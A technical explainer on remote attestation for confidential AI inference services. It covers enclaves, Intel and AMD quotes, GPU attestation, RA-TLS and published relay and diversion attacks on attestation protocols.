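# Remote attestation for AI services, and schemes that tie verification to the data

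## What a client has to trust when it sends data to an AI service

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone far away which software it is running. The proof is a statement signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for, so the recipient does not have to take the computer owner's word for it. Attestation is part of confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry reference, defines confidential computing as protecting data during processing by running the program in an attested environment that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Such environments have many names, including trusted execution environment, confidential virtual machine and secure enclave. Here, "enclave" refers to all of them.

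AI services have adopted remote attestation because people send them private data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a service of that name for requests that need more computing power than a phone or laptop has. In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Other designs are harder for outsiders to assess. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, notes that Google publishes neither source code nor binaries for its Private AI Compute service, and that Anthropic's white paper on the subject came without deployable software.

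### One note on its way to a model

Suppose a hospital group gives its staff 10,000 tablets. Nurses and doctors write notes about patients, and the tablets send the notes to a language model that drafts summaries. An AI company runs the model on 50 machines that it rents from a cloud provider, and any of the machines may answer any tablet. Assume for now that they are ordinary servers without enclaves.

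The tablet sends the note over TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, so nobody on the hospital's Wi-Fi or the internet can read it in transit. But TLS protects data only up to the machine where the connection ends. In many services that machine is a load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers behind it, and the note is plain text again there. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that logs thousands of users' requests during troubleshooting.

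The balancer passes the note to one of the 50 servers, where more parties can access it. *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's description of its own enclave-based product, lists these parties for a typical hosted service. The cloud provider can read anything in the machine's memory because it supplies the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The AI company runs the software that loads the model and answers requests. The model may come from a third company.

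Administrators can do harm without meaning to. During an outage they often use remote access that overrides the normal restrictions, and Apple points out that someone backing up a live server in a hurry could copy users' data along with everything else. Criminals who steal an administrator's password get the same access. Other tenants, the customers whose programs share the physical machine, are also a risk. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that tenants should reach only their own resources but may learn about their neighbours through flaws in the isolation, or escape it and gain administrator access.

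Most people who can read the note at this stage can also change it. An administrator who can write to the server's memory could alter a dose in a summary or replace the model with a cheaper one. The tablet would show the result with no sign of the change.

### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Data can be in transit over a network, at rest on a disk, or in use by a program. Encrypting data in transit or at rest is routine, but encrypting it while a language model uses it is difficult. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the model's work as a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, that need the actual values of the input and the model's weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI at the scale and speed that services need. The Confidential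 Computing Consortium also notes that homomorphic encryption by itself cannot ensure that the server carried out the correct operations.

The processor keeps an enclave's memory encrypted under a key that no other software can obtain. It decrypts data only as the enclave's program works on it, and encrypts the results before they go back to memory. The operating system, the hypervisor and the administrators are outside the enclave. Together with the physical machine, they make up the *host*, which can start the enclave and carry messages to it but should learn nothing about what happens inside.

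From the tablet, though, an enclave looks like any other server. An operator could instead run an ordinary program that gives the same answers and stores every note. The isolation therefore helps the hospital only if the tablet, or someone acting for it, can verify that the enclave is there.

### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The US standards agency NIST asks that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two inputs that produce the same output. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for software. The hardware hashes the code and configuration that the host loads into an enclave, and the result is the enclave's *measurement*. Changing one byte of that code changes the measurement.

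Symmetric encryption uses the same key to lock and to unlock, and it is fast. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys: anyone may have the public key and encrypt with it, while only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is much slower, so practical systems use both, an arrangement known as hybrid encryption. The tablet

1. picks a random symmetric key *k*,
2. encrypts the note with *k*,
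3. encrypts *k* with the recipient's public key, and
4. sends both results.

The recipient uses its private key to recover *k*, and *k* to recover the note. The Internet Research Task Force's specification *Hybrid Public Key Encryption* explains that systems combine the two types of key because public keys are easier to manage and symmetric keys perform better. Hybrid encryption also lets a sender address several machines with little extra computation, since it encrypts the long note once and then encrypts only the short key *k* for each machine. Apple's devices do this when they encrypt a request's key for a small group of servers that they have checked.

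A digital signature also needs a key pair. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. To show whose public key it is, a better-known party can sign a certificate, which states that a certain key belongs to a certain holder. Certificates can form a chain. A chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for the key in a particular processor. A tablet that holds only the root key can then check each certificate in turn to verify the key of a processor it has never connected to before.

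The last part is the nonce, a random number used once. Signatures do not expire on their own, so a dishonest host could record a signed statement from an uncompromised machine and replay it later from a compromised one. The client can prevent this by sending a fresh nonce and rejecting any signed statement that does not contain it.

Attestation combines these parts in a signed statement, called a *quote*, which a *verifier* checks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the check to three conditions: the signature leads back to the chip maker, the measurement matches one the verifier trusts, and the nonce is fresh.

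### What the attacker may do

Enclave designs assume that outside software may be hostile, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suppose that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave. The host may read and alter network traffic and disks, load the wrong program, feed the right program false inputs, or interrupt it at awkward moments. ANSSI cites several attacks in which researchers used unexpected hypervisor interrupts to change what a confidential virtual machine did next. The program inside the enclave therefore has to treat whatever the host supplies as hostile, which ordinary operating systems were not designed to do.

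Enclaves do not prevent denial of service, because the host can always switch the machine off. A hospital that depends on the summaries needs another way to work when the service is unavailable. The host can also see metadata about the traffic. Cohere lists timing, message sizes and the choice of model among the things an observer can still learn.

The definitions start to differ on physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects enclaves to withstand basic ones, such as plugging a malicious device into a port or reading memory chips after cooling them, but not long, invasive attacks on the processor itself. ANSSI says that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) treats the hypervisor and host operating system as adversaries, while noting that the cloud provider controls physical access to the machines.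 The hospital therefore distrusts the provider's software but relies on its physical security. It also cannot tell from a quote who operates the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation doesn't include this information, so a genuine chip can pass whether it is in a guarded data centre or somebody's garage.

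Side channels are a further exception. They leak information through something other than the data itself, such as power use or the time a calculation takes. The consortium's example is a program that works through a secret number bit by bit, with one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. Anyone who can measure the processor's power use closely enough can read off the secret. Adding a dummy operation after every 0 closes that leak, but the programmer has to think of it. Some side channels need no physical access, and according to ANSSI, vendors do not count several well-known kinds among the attacks they mitigate. So the hardware does not stop quite everything the host may try in software.

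ANSSI recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence but considers them too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who fear their provider to choose another one or use their own machines. Apple seems to share some of this worry. On Google's machines, it does not rely on confidential computing alone, but also holds the host's software to its rules on inspection and privileged access. For the hospital, an enclave protects well against careless logging, curious staff and stolen passwords, but less well against a cloud provider that sets out to read the notes.

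### Real hardware, expected software, good software

People often say that attestation shows a server to be "trustworthy", which runs together three different questions.

The verifier uses the certificate chain to check that a genuine processor signed the quote. It also confirms that the processor's isolation features are switched on and that its firmware has the latest security fixes. ANSSI finds that solution providers support these checks fairly well. On their own, the checks show only that an enclave exists somewhere.

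Checking that the software is the expected one requires comparing the measurement with a *reference value*, the measurement that approved software should produce. But the measurement covers only what the host loaded at the start. A program may load more code afterwards, so the initial code has to check each later piece before running it. On rented confidential virtual machines, the cloud provider often supplies the first piece of code and does not always let customers review it.

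No processor can measure whether that software behaves well. If the hospital's approved program contains a debugging feature that writes notes to an outside log, the notes will leak even though the quote is valid and the measurement matches. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, says that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. The same limit applies to the model's answers. Bicakci, writing about AI systems that score grant proposals, stresses that attestation can establish which model and rubric processed a submission, but not that the score was fair.

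ANSSI argues that a provider's "confidential service" stays under the provider's control and that users can never meaningfully attest it. That is a reasonable description of a closed service, but it seems too strong for designs in which the provider publishes its software, outsiders inspect it, and the client sends data only to servers running that software, as Apple's devices do. Cohere takes a similar approach, with open code that others can rebuild and compare, though it concedes that some low-level firmware from its suppliers remains closed.

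### Two ways to arrange the check

Suppose the hospital's 50 machines run enclaves. In the more familiar arrangement, a tablet checks what a machine is running before sending it a note. The tablet contacts the service, receives a quote, verifies it or has a verifier do so, and encrypts the note with a public key that the quote contains. The tablet can't send the note until someone has produced and checked evidence about that particular machine, and it needs up-to-date reference values or a verifier that has them.

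The alternative, *data-centric attestation*, is to encrypt the note so that only an approved enclave can read it, without first asking which enclave that will be. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a version in which a key service holds the decryption key and gives access only to an enclave that presents a satisfactory quote. *LATTEO* (Kumar, Panwar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attribute-based encryption, in which a key opens the data only if its holder has the right attributes. A separate enclave checks each machine in advance and gives keys to those that pass, so a client can infer from a machine's ability to decrypt that it passed the check. A tablet in a ward with poor reception could encrypt a note at once and upload it an hour later to whichever of the 50 machines was free.

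Both arrangements end with hybrid encryption to an enclave. They differ in who examines the machine and when. Under data-centric attestation the tablet has less to do, but the hospital must trust whoever issues or guards the keys, because a careless key holder could admit a machine that the tablet would have rejected.

Kumar and colleagues designed their scheme for federated learning, in which many clients train one model together, coordinated by a central server. Each client keeps its raw data and sends only model updates. The server may wait for all the clients before combining their updates (synchronous) or add each update as it arrives (asynchronous). Here too, clients cannot see inside the server, and their updates can reveal a good deal about the raw data. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) write from experience at Google that current systems offer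 little means of verifying what the server does. They propose remote attestation in both directions, so that clients and servers can check each other's code.

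## How enclave remote attestation works, step by step

Suppose a hospital tablet connects to one of the 50 machines, and that machine has an Intel processor. Intel offers two kinds of enclave. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolates a single program, while Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a whole virtual machine, which can run an ordinary operating system and model server without changes. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidential AI platform built on TDX and says that SGX's difficult programming model and poor software compatibility held back its adoption. TDX uses SGX's mechanism for signing quotes, so the steps below apply to both, with small differences.

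### From measurement to quote

The processor measures an SGX program while the host loads it. On TDX, a protected Intel component called the TDX module measures the virtual machine's initial image. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) architecture for remote attestation, describes how the measuring can continue from there. Read-only code measures the bootloader before handing control to it, and the bootloader then does the same for the operating system's kernel. The order matters because a tampered bootloader that measured itself could report the hash of a clean one.

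The tablet now sends a nonce. The summarising program asks the processor for a local report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data, often a hash of the nonce and the program's public key. The report contains these bytes, the measurement, and the version numbers of the processor's security components. On TDX, it also contains a measurement of the TDX module, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes.

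The processor protects the report with a message authentication code, a short tag that it computes with a symmetric key. Only enclaves on the same machine can check the tag, so the tablet cannot verify the report yet. The host passes the report to the *quoting enclave*, a small program supplied by Intel, but cannot alter the report without invalidating the tag. The quoting enclave checks the tag and signs the report with its attestation key, which produces the quote.

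The tablet has no reason to trust that key at first, because the machine generated it locally. In the manual for its *ECDSA Quote Library API*, Intel (2025) explains how the key gets its credentials:

1. The quoting enclave obtains a report about itself, with a hash of its public attestation key in the 64 bytes.
2. Another Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, signs this report with a key that it derives from secrets in the chip's fuses.
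3. Intel publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

The chain runs from Intel's root key to the processor's certificate, then to the attestation key, and then to the quote. The processor's certified key depends on both the chip and its patch level, so the machine gets a new key and certificate after a security update. An attacker who extracted the old key through a firmware flaw can't use it to impersonate the patched machine.

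### The verifier's decision

Bicakci's three conditions, described earlier, cover the core of the check. For a quote *q*, the full decision is a conjunction:

accept(*q*) = genuine(*q*) ∧ unrevoked(*q*) ∧ patched(*q*) ∧ no-debug(*q*) ∧ expected(*q*) ∧ fresh(*q*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failure is enough to reject the quote.

| Condition | What the verifier checks | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
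| genuine | Every signature is valid, from the quote up to Intel's root key | A host that invents a quote or imitates an enclave in software |
| unrevoked | No key or certificate in the chain is on a revocation list | A host that uses a key known to have leaked |
| patched | The version numbers meet the required security level | A real enclave on firmware with a known flaw |
| no-debug | The enclave is not in debugging mode | A host that reads the enclave's memory through a debugger |
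| expected | The measurement matches a reference value | A modified program, or a different one |
| fresh | The caller-chosen data contains the tablet's nonce | A recording of an old quote |

The second and third checks need collateral from Intel's certification service, which supplies processor certificates, revocation lists, patch-level data and the identity of the genuine quoting enclave. Most quotes already include the processor's certificates, so the verifier usually has to fetch only the rest.

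Intel's verification function takes the quote, the collateral and a date, but no reference value or expected nonce, so the calling program has to compare the quote against those itself. A program that skips this check could accept a genuine quote from the wrong software. If the collateral has expired, the function sets a separate warning flag but can still return a successful result. That matters if the host supplies the collateral, because an old revocation list won't include keys that Intel revoked later. For verifiers without a reliable clock, Intel suggests checking the serial numbers of the revocation list and patch data against a known minimum.

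Patch level is also less clear-cut than the formula implies. The function has nine possible results. An invalid signature or a revoked key means rejection, but the caller must decide whether to accept "out of date" or "configuration needed". Under Intel's strict rule, the caller accepts only if the function succeeds, no collateral has expired and the result is "OK". Intel also gives operators a grace period before it declares unpatched machines out of date, and a verifier can extend that period under its own policy. For the hospital, a strict policy could make all 50 machines unusable until the AI company patches them, while a lenient one would let notes reach machines with a published flaw.

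Once every condition holds, the tablet can release its secrets. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes this as the last step, with the client opening a secure channel or handing over keys only after it has validated the quote. The tablet must also make sure that the channel ends inside the enclave that produced the quote, which the next section covers.

### Group signatures and ordinary certificates

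Intel's older scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), used group signatures. Each processor held its own signing key but belonged to a group, and a valid signature showed only that some member of the group had produced it. The client could therefore verify an enclave without learning which processor it ran on. That made sense when SGX was in laptops and desktops, where a signature tied to one chip could have helped a website track the owner.

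Clients sent EPID quotes to Intel's online service for verification. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* notes that both the machine and the client needed internet access. Intel could therefore see every verification request, and an outage at Intel could stop attestation everywhere.

The newer scheme uses the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA), an ordinary signature method, with the certificate chain described above. Anyone who has the collateral can check a quote. Intel provides software for a local caching service, which lets a data centre hand out collateral without contacting Intel each time. Intel recommends ECDSA for networks that can't reach the internet, and for organisations that want to keep attestation decisions in-house or avoid a single point of verification. But the operator has more infrastructure to run, and the machine loses its anonymity because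 every quote from the same quoting enclave on that machine contains the same identifier. Few people will mind this in a data centre, and some operators need the identifier.

By 2022, Intel had dropped EPID from its newer large server processors, saying that data centre customers preferred ECDSA because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. On 2 April 2025, Intel discontinued the EPID attestation service and directed users to ECDSA attestation or to Intel Tiber Trust Authority, a verifier service that it runs. Older designs that send quotes to the EPID service now need a replacement for that step.

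With ECDSA-based attestation, a verifier doesn't need to contact Intel for each check, but it still has to trust Intel. Intel writes the quoting enclave, certifies the processors and decides which patch levels are current.

### AMD processors and Trusted Platform Modules

AMD's SEV-SNP isolates virtual machines, as TDX does, but needs no quoting enclave. A security processor inside the chip measures the virtual machine at launch and signs the report with a key that depends on the chip and its firmware version. Certificates link that key to AMD's root key. The virtual machine can add its own data when it requests the report, so the nonce works the same way. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, describes an optional Identity Block that lets the virtual machine's owner commit to an expected measurement in advance.

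A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is an older and more limited device, usually a small chip on the motherboard. It stores measurements in special registers and signs them on request, but it does not isolate programs or encrypt their memory. Another component has to collect the measurements and supply them to the TPM, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, so the signed result is only as trustworthy as that component.

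TPMs are still used in confidential computing because cloud providers often give a virtual machine a software version, called a virtual TPM. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which wraps TDX and SEV-SNP reports in evidence from a virtual TPM. Trustee, an open-source verifier, therefore has to treat the wrapped and unwrapped versions as four different platforms. The verifier should also establish where the virtual TPM runs, because a host that controlled it could feed it any measurements.

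### Why the GPU needs its own quote

Most of a large language model's calculations run on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate device with its own memory and firmware. The CPU's quote doesn't cover the GPU, so if the GPU were in its ordinary mode, the host could read patients' notes from GPU memory while the quote remained valid.

NVIDIA's data centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks the host from accessing protected memory and encrypts data sent between the GPU and the CPU. On machines with several GPUs, it can also encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing confidential programs across many machines, explains that the confidential mode requires a CPU with enclave support and that the CPU anchors the attestation.

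In Schambach and colleagues' description, GPU attestation begins when a program in the CPU enclave sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and its measurements, signed with a key that it created when it started up. A permanent identity key in the device certifies the start-up key. The verifier checks the certificate chain up to NVIDIA and uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked. It then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares each measurement with them. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier's output also includes whether secure boot is on and whether the debugging facilities are enabled.

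The operator can leave these checks to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token. NVIDIA runs the service in its own attested enclave and collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. A local verifier reduces the dependence on NVIDIA but doesn't remove it. *GPU remote attestation with Intel Trust Authority* (Intel, 2026) explains that Intel's local option still gets reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. Without the local option, Intel's service can't issue a token during an NVIDIA outage, and the nonce may expire during a long delay.

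A machine with eight GPUs needs eight reports. MITRE's draft *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) would reject the whole machine if any one report failed. A dishonest host could also try to exploit the separate reports by presenting a good report from one GPU and sending the notes to another.

There are several ways to tie the evidence together:

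- Spina and colleagues derive the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's, so the verifier can recalculate it and reject a report from another session.
- *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's report in the caller-chosen data of the TDX quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice this has to mean a hash of the report. Intel's signature chain then covers both.
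- Intel's service collects the two pieces of evidence separately, checks the TDX quote, has the GPU's report checked and returns one token with both results.

None of these methods proves by itself that the attested GPU is the one that will receive the notes. That assurance depends on the software inside the CPU enclave, which exchanges encryption keys with the GPU and must refuse to use any GPU it hasn't checked. The CPU's measurement covers this software, so trust in the GPU has to rest on the CPU's attestation.

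Even when a GPU's report is valid, the host may still see some of the GPU's traffic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examined how NVIDIA's driver communicates with the GPU in confidential mode. The driver encrypted the commands but left queue positions and message headers readable in memory that the host controls. A host could use the headers to guess what kind of command was running. It could also change the queue positions to repeat, reorder or skip the encrypted commands.

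### Who checks for whom

*RFC 9334* provides a common vocabulary for these arrangements, known as RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures). The machine being checked is the *attester*, and its quote is *evidence*. A *verifier* evaluates the evidence and issues an *attestation result*. The tablet acts on that result, so it is the *relying party*. Intel and NVIDIA are *endorsers*, which vouch for the hardware, and the AI company is a *reference value provider*. If the hospital's IT department owns both the verifier and the tablets, it sets the policies that each applies. One party can have several roles. For example, a tablet that checks quotes itself is both relying party and verifier.

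If the verifier is a separate service, messages can take two routes. In the *background-check* pattern, the machine sends its quote to the tablet, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for an answer, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former school. The tablet can choose a new nonce each time, so the answer reflects the machine's current state. But the verifier must be available whenever a tablet checks a machine, and it can learn which tablets are using the service.

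In the *passport* pattern, the machine sends its quote to the verifier and gets back a signed token, which it can show to any number of tablets. A tablet then needs only the verifier's public key and a rule for which tokens to accept. With 50 machines and 10,000 tablets, this cuts the verifier's work considerably. But a token issued in the morning can't reflect a key that Intel revokes at noon, so someone has to decide how long tokens stay valid.

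Either way, the tablet has to trust the verifier's result. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious relying party could ask the verifier to attest itself first. This helps, but the tablet then has to evaluate at least one piece of evidence itself. Spina and colleagues recommend that services disclose any intermediaries between the hardware and the client. A certificate chain that ends at the chip maker's root key requires trust only in the chip maker's keys. A token from a verifier run by a cloud provider or the chip maker also requires trust in the verifier's operators. A single AI service may well use both, with a direct chain for the CPU and an NVIDIA token for the GPU.

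The verifier can itself be attacked, because it parses data from machines that may be hostile. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that existing verifiers use a separate plug-in for each platform, and that a bug in one plug-in can compromise the checks for all the other platforms. They propose that the machine send or name the checking code along with its quote. The verifier runs this code in a sandbox and includes its hash in the result, so a client can refuse results from code it doesn't recognise. This design limits the damage from a bug, but somebody still has to approve the checking code for each platform.

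### From a hash to source code

A verifier can tell what a program does from its measurement only after someone has read the source code, compiled it and shown that the result has the same measurement.

Ordinary software often fails at the second step. Compilers and packaging tools may record the date, a folder name or the order in which they processed the files. Two people who compile identical source code can therefore get programs that behave alike but have different hashes. In a *reproducible build*, the developer removes such differences and fixes the version of every tool, so that the same source always gives the same bytes. A security firm hired by the hospital could then review the code, build it and compare its measurement with the one in the quote. For a confidential virtual machine, the firm would also have to rebuild the operating system and libraries, because the measurement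 depends on them too.

If outsiders can't reproduce the build, they have to take the developer's word for the reference value. This is true of NVIDIA's firmware, because NVIDIA supplies both the code and the values to compare it with. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says the proprietary design and lack of public specifications make a thorough security check difficult. Spina and colleagues propose that verifiers look for signatures on software images and a signed list of components. Both are useful, but a signature identifies who approved a program without revealing what is in it.

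Every software update changes the measurement. Suppose the AI company updates its 50 machines over an afternoon. The tablets need the new reference value before the first machine restarts, and must keep accepting the old one until the last machine has finished. They should then drop the old value, because otherwise the host could restart the old version, with whatever flaw the update fixed, and still obtain a quote that the tablets accept. A tablet that was offline all week may have only the old value and reject every machine.

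With SGX, a verifier can avoid this by accepting any program that a particular developer has signed, provided its security version number is high enough. Intel identifies its own quoting enclave this way. The tablets then need no new value for each release, but whoever holds the signing key can approve a version that copies every note, and the tablets will accept it. Public logs of approved software, covered in a later section, are meant to make such a release visible.

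### What a valid quote leaves open

Reviewed and correctly measured software can still have bugs, or features that expose the data it is meant to protect. Schambach and colleagues give an example from Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a group of machines. An administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read the data there. The machine's quote stays valid because the verifier approved the software that lets the administrator in. Schambach and colleagues respond by attesting the AI program separately, giving decryption keys only to that program, and disabling the operating system's tools for copying memory.

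A quote covers only the machine's starting state, so Spina and colleagues propose collecting new evidence for as long as a program runs, every 60 seconds by default. This evidence covers changes to the kernel, newly started programs and outgoing connections. Their basic kernel checks would still miss an attacker who redirects functions through the operating system's tracing tools, unless the monitor looks for that specifically.

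A quote also doesn't show where the machine is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes using network measurements to test an operator's claim about location. Such tests can show that a claimed location doesn't fit the measurements, which is easier than confirming the correct one.

Another option is to trust particular machines instead of every genuine Intel processor. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that accept only listed devices, partly because someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in more ways. ECDSA attestation suits this approach because the verification library can return a processor identifier, which Intel suggests using for ownership checks. EPID was designed to hide the processor's identity. The hospital could ask its cloud provider for a list of the processors in a guarded building, but it would have to trust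 the provider about where they are.

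## Tying the attestation to the connection

A host can read the hospital's notes without forging a quote. It can start the approved program in a genuine enclave and place an ordinary program of its own between that enclave and the network. When a tablet connects and sends a nonce, the ordinary program passes the nonce to the enclave and returns the enclave's quote. The quote meets all six conditions from the previous section, but the tablet's TLS connection ends in the ordinary program, which can copy each note before passing it on.

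This is a man-in-the-middle attack. The quote proves that a sound enclave exists somewhere and has just received the nonce, but it contains nothing about the connection that delivered it. To prevent the attack, the quote has to authenticate a key that only the enclave holds, and the tablet has to rely on that key when it sets up the connection.

### RA-TLS

A TLS server normally sends a certificate when a client connects. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, put the quote inside that certificate, a design known as RA-TLS:

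1. When the enclave starts, it generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory.
2. It puts a hash of the public key in the caller-chosen data and obtains a quote.
3. It creates a certificate for the public key, adds the quote and the collateral as extra fields, and signs the certificate itself.
4. When a tablet connects, the enclave sends the certificate and uses the private key to sign part of the handshake, the opening exchange of a TLS connection.
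5. The tablet checks the quote, compares the measurement with its reference value, and confirms that the hash in the quote matches the public key in the certificate. If any check fails, it ends the connection.

The host's ordinary program can no longer impersonate the enclave. If it sends its own certificate with the enclave's quote attached, the hash doesn't match. If it sends the enclave's certificate, it can't sign the handshake because it lacks the private key. It can still forward the encrypted traffic, as a load balancer would, but it can't read the notes.

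RA-TLS doesn't change the TLS protocol, and existing TLS libraries let an application add its own certificate checks. Knauth and colleagues built prototypes for three of them. The main drawback they report is certificate size. A typical web certificate is about 1,100 bytes, while an RA-TLS certificate is about 6,200 with Intel's older EPID scheme and at least 11,000 with ECDSA. Compression can roughly halve the size, and clients could fetch the slow-changing collateral separately and cache it.

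The certificate key usually only authenticates the handshake. To encrypt the traffic, the two sides run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends a temporary public value, called a key share, and both compute the same secret. Because every connection gets a new secret, someone who steals the certificate key can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier, a property called forward secrecy. The thief could still impersonate the enclave in new connections.

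### Diversion to another genuine machine

In ordinary TLS, a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to a particular domain name. An RA-TLS enclave signs its own certificate, and Knauth and colleagues acknowledged that as a result the key is no longer tied to a domain name. A tablet would therefore accept any genuine machine that runs the approved program, whoever owns it.

In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) use the term "diversion" for the resulting attack, in which an attacker on the network steers the client to a different server. They trace it to designs that replace TLS's check of the server's identity with attestation, although clients need both.

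Diversion to another well-guarded machine may do little harm, since the approved program handles the notes there too. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that the attacker can physically attack, and proposes proving which organisation owns each machine. Knauth and colleagues suggested the simpler remedy of having a certificate authority sign the certificate that contains the quote. That restores the name, but a name shared by all 50 machines wouldn't tell them apart.

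### Relay attacks and CVE-2026-33697

RA-TLS stops man-in-the-middle attacks only while the private key stays in the enclave. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a paper accepted by the European security conference ESORICS in 2026, examines what happens if the key leaks. In a relay attack, the client accepts a genuine quote from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the findings as diversion attacks, but the researchers treat relay and diversion attacks separately, and their relay model starts from a protocol in which they have already fixed diversion.

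The assumed attacker controls the network and can pass a client's nonce to a genuine enclave. To defeat the stronger designs, the attacker also needs a copy of the enclave's temporary TLS key. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists three ways to get one: physical access to the server, side channels, and transient execution attacks, which exploit work a processor does speculatively. Sardar and colleagues add poor random numbers, copied virtual machines and malicious set-up. They cite AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, but say this doesn't show that any particular service generated a weak key. The attacker does not need the hardware's attestation key, and a later section covers theft of that key.

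The researchers used ProVerif, a tool that assumes the cryptographic operations are unbreakable and searches for ways to defeat a protocol by intercepting, combining and replaying messages. They checked whether an accepted quote must belong to the same connection as three successive secrets: the Diffie-Hellman secret, the key that encrypts the handshake, and the key that encrypts the application's data, which for the hospital is the notes.

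They tested seven choices for the caller-chosen data in the quote. Between them, three products have used two of these: Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp; Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which runs confidential containers; and Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform. The early exporter in the table is a value that TLS can derive from the client's first message.

| Value in the quote | Where designers used it |
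|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Earlier version of Private Processing |
| Separate attestation nonce | No system named |
| Early exporter | No system named |
| Server's public key | No system named; RA-TLS also uses this value, but creates the quote before the handshake |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, the Confidential Computing Consortium's reference implementation, and the updated Private Processing specification |
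| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

None of the seven prevents relay attacks. An attacker can forward a nonce, and a public key identifies the key pair but doesn't show who else has the private key. The client needs to know that only it and the enclave have the session secret, but none of these values depends on that secret. Sardar and colleagues propose a stronger binding, but conclude that attestation during the handshake may never be able to cover the key for application data. TLS derives that key from messages that include the server's certificate, so a quote inside the certificate can't contain it.

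In May 2026, Nathanael Ritz reported on IETF mailing lists that the flaw also appeared in his model of a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. His model builds on the original and shares some of its limitations, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

The importance of the result depends on how the key might leak. *TEE Anchor* counts designs that put the server's certificate in the quote as robust, which is reasonable if the enclave keeps its key secret. Binding the quote to the session secret would protect clients when only the TLS key has leaked. It wouldn't help against an attacker who controls the enclave's program, because that attacker could request a quote with any data in it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which reflects high potential harm but also high attack complexity and a need for local access.

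### What the vendors did

CVE-2026-33697 formally covers only Cocos AI, from version 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The researchers reported the flaw in October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it in December. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* includes the company's own product among the affected systems. No patch was available when the CVE appeared in March 2026. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, the November update of a document by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), reports that Cocos AI later moved to attestation after the handshake in version 0.9.0. Privasys, another vendor, made the same change in September. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its reference implementation in July, and the IETF draft's authors withdrew it a day later.

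Edgeless Systems published an advisory on 29 July 2026 that acknowledged relay attacks on Contrast. In November, the researchers still listed Contrast as vulnerable.

In March, Sardar (2026) listed Meta's Private Processing as binding the quote only to the client's TLS nonce, even after the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it. In the researchers' model, an attacker could defeat that method by forwarding messages, without stealing a key. Meta's updated specification adds the server's public key, which should stop simple forwarding. Sardar and colleagues still consider it vulnerable because the quote isn't tied to the connection.

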